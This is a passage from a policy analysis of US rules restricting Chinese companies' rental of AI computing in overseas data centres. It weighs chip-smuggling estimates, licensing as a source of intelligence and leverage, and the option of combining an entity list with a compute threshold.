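It is too early to tell whether the rule has slowed Chinese AI. Existing data centres can still apply for licences, and most of the training for a model released in December 2026 probably happened before the rule. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and run finished models overseas. The rule would allow this at small sites that stay below its threshold.

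How much Chinese developers lose by moving their computing back to China depends on the chips they can get there. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. That is more than the estimated 670,000 H100-equivalents of rented computing.

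Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Most of that gap need not be suspicious, because China records imports by where the server was made, while Taiwan records exports by their first destination. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figure.

The prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers could explain. That is good evidence of a trade in AI servers, but it doesn't show how many were traded illegally. Since January 2026 BIS has been willing to license some sales of H200s to China, so licensed machines could account for part of the 2026 trade. The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts also relies on private data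 that outsiders cannot check.

If the estimate is roughly right, a large developer that loses its rented chips may still have other American chips. That weakens any control on renting, whether BIS applies it to ten Chinese companies or all of them. The loss could be more serious for a start-up with no large data centre at home and no contacts among smugglers.

### Intelligence and bargaining power

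Tan's two further reasons for leaving access open, intelligence and leverage, favour a short list over a complete ban. After BIS listed 40 users, it could in principle still watch the other 960 and threaten to add them to the list.

The November rule gives up less than a complete ban would. Smaller customers can stay in overseas data centres, and operators that want to keep large ones have to apply for licences. To apply, operators need to know who their Chinese customers are, and BIS can ask for that information before it decides. Customers' identities and chip counts are less useful than knowing what a developer is training, but BIS had no routine source for even these before November. It will get no information from operators that close a Chinese account instead of applying.

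Licensing also lets BIS use the threat of a cut-off more than once, because it can approve a data centre for a year, attach conditions and refuse to renew.

### Combining a list with a threshold

A list and a headquarters test make different errors, so BIS could use one to make up for the other's. It could set the threshold at zero for named military and security users and keep a higher one for other Chinese companies. In the invented population, suppose BIS has the worse list, the one that misses the large company of concern. Combining that list with the November threshold would restrict 50 users, made up of the 40 on the list and the ten large renters.

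| Approach | Precision by users | Coverage by users | Coverage by computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worse list alone | 75% | 60% | 8% |
| November rule alone | 10% | 2% | 90% |
| Both together | 62% | 62% | 98% |

The combination covers 31 of the 50 users of concern, including the one with most of the computing. It costs suppliers only slightly more than the November rule alone, because the 40 listed users rent so little. It would still miss 19 small and medium-sized users that BIS had failed to identify.

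BIS could probably make this change without a new law, because section 744.24 already controls the supply and use of the chips. It would need to require a licence when a data centre provides any amount of computing to a listed party, and state that it will review applications with a presumption of denial. The conditions it attached to H200 sales in January 2026 are a useful model, because they bar listed and military users but only require information about other users.

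The drawback of a zero threshold for named users is that every data centre would have to screen even its small customers and deal with the resulting false alerts. Under the November rule alone, an operator with 50 H100s does not have to check its customers, because it could not reach the threshold even if it rented every chip to Chinese companies. With a zero threshold for named users, it would have to check each tenant against the list, though automatic screening would make this manageable.

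BIS would also have to decide how high to set the threshold for everyone else. The present 12,000,000 TPP looks low if the aim is to stop only the training of leading models. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in the earlier example of customer checks, would take about 32,500 H100s 90 days, running at 40% of peak speed. Their combined TPP would be about 515 million, 43 times the present threshold. If the threshold were near that level, the Osaka data centre could accept its car maker without asking the US government.

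But a developer with 30,000 H100s could then train for a little longer and do much other research in the meantime. A compromise would be a limit of 50 or 100 million TPP, equal to roughly 3,000 to 6,000 H100s, which would exempt most ordinary companies and still cover any single site suitable for training a leading model in a reasonable time.

Counting chips by customer would suit this design better than counting them by data centre. Restrictions on the Beijing game developer in Osaka would no longer depend on what other customers in the data centre rented, and a large company could not avoid restrictions by spreading its rentals across ten operators. However, somebody would have to add up each customer's chips across operators. Nvidia may be best placed to do this, but the government would then rely on a company that profits from selling more chips.

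Another way to combine the two approaches would be to keep the headquarters test but let BIS approve named Chinese companies in advance. A Chinese car maker, for example, could open its ownership and projects to inspection once, and any data centre could then provide it with computing power up to an agreed limit. BIS would learn more about these companies than it could from outside, because they would have a reason to cooperate.

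The choice between naming the companies to restrict and naming the companies to approve matters most when BIS is slow. If BIS takes a year to publish a restriction, a military supplier can keep renting computing power in the meantime. A year's delay in approving a car maker would instead leave it without access and the data centre without its business. Given how long BIS has left restrictions unpublished after approving them, a government worried mainly about military use has reason to prefer delays in approving companies, at least for large amounts of computing. A year's wait would be hard to justify for a company that wants 50 chips, unless BIS had reason to suspect the company.
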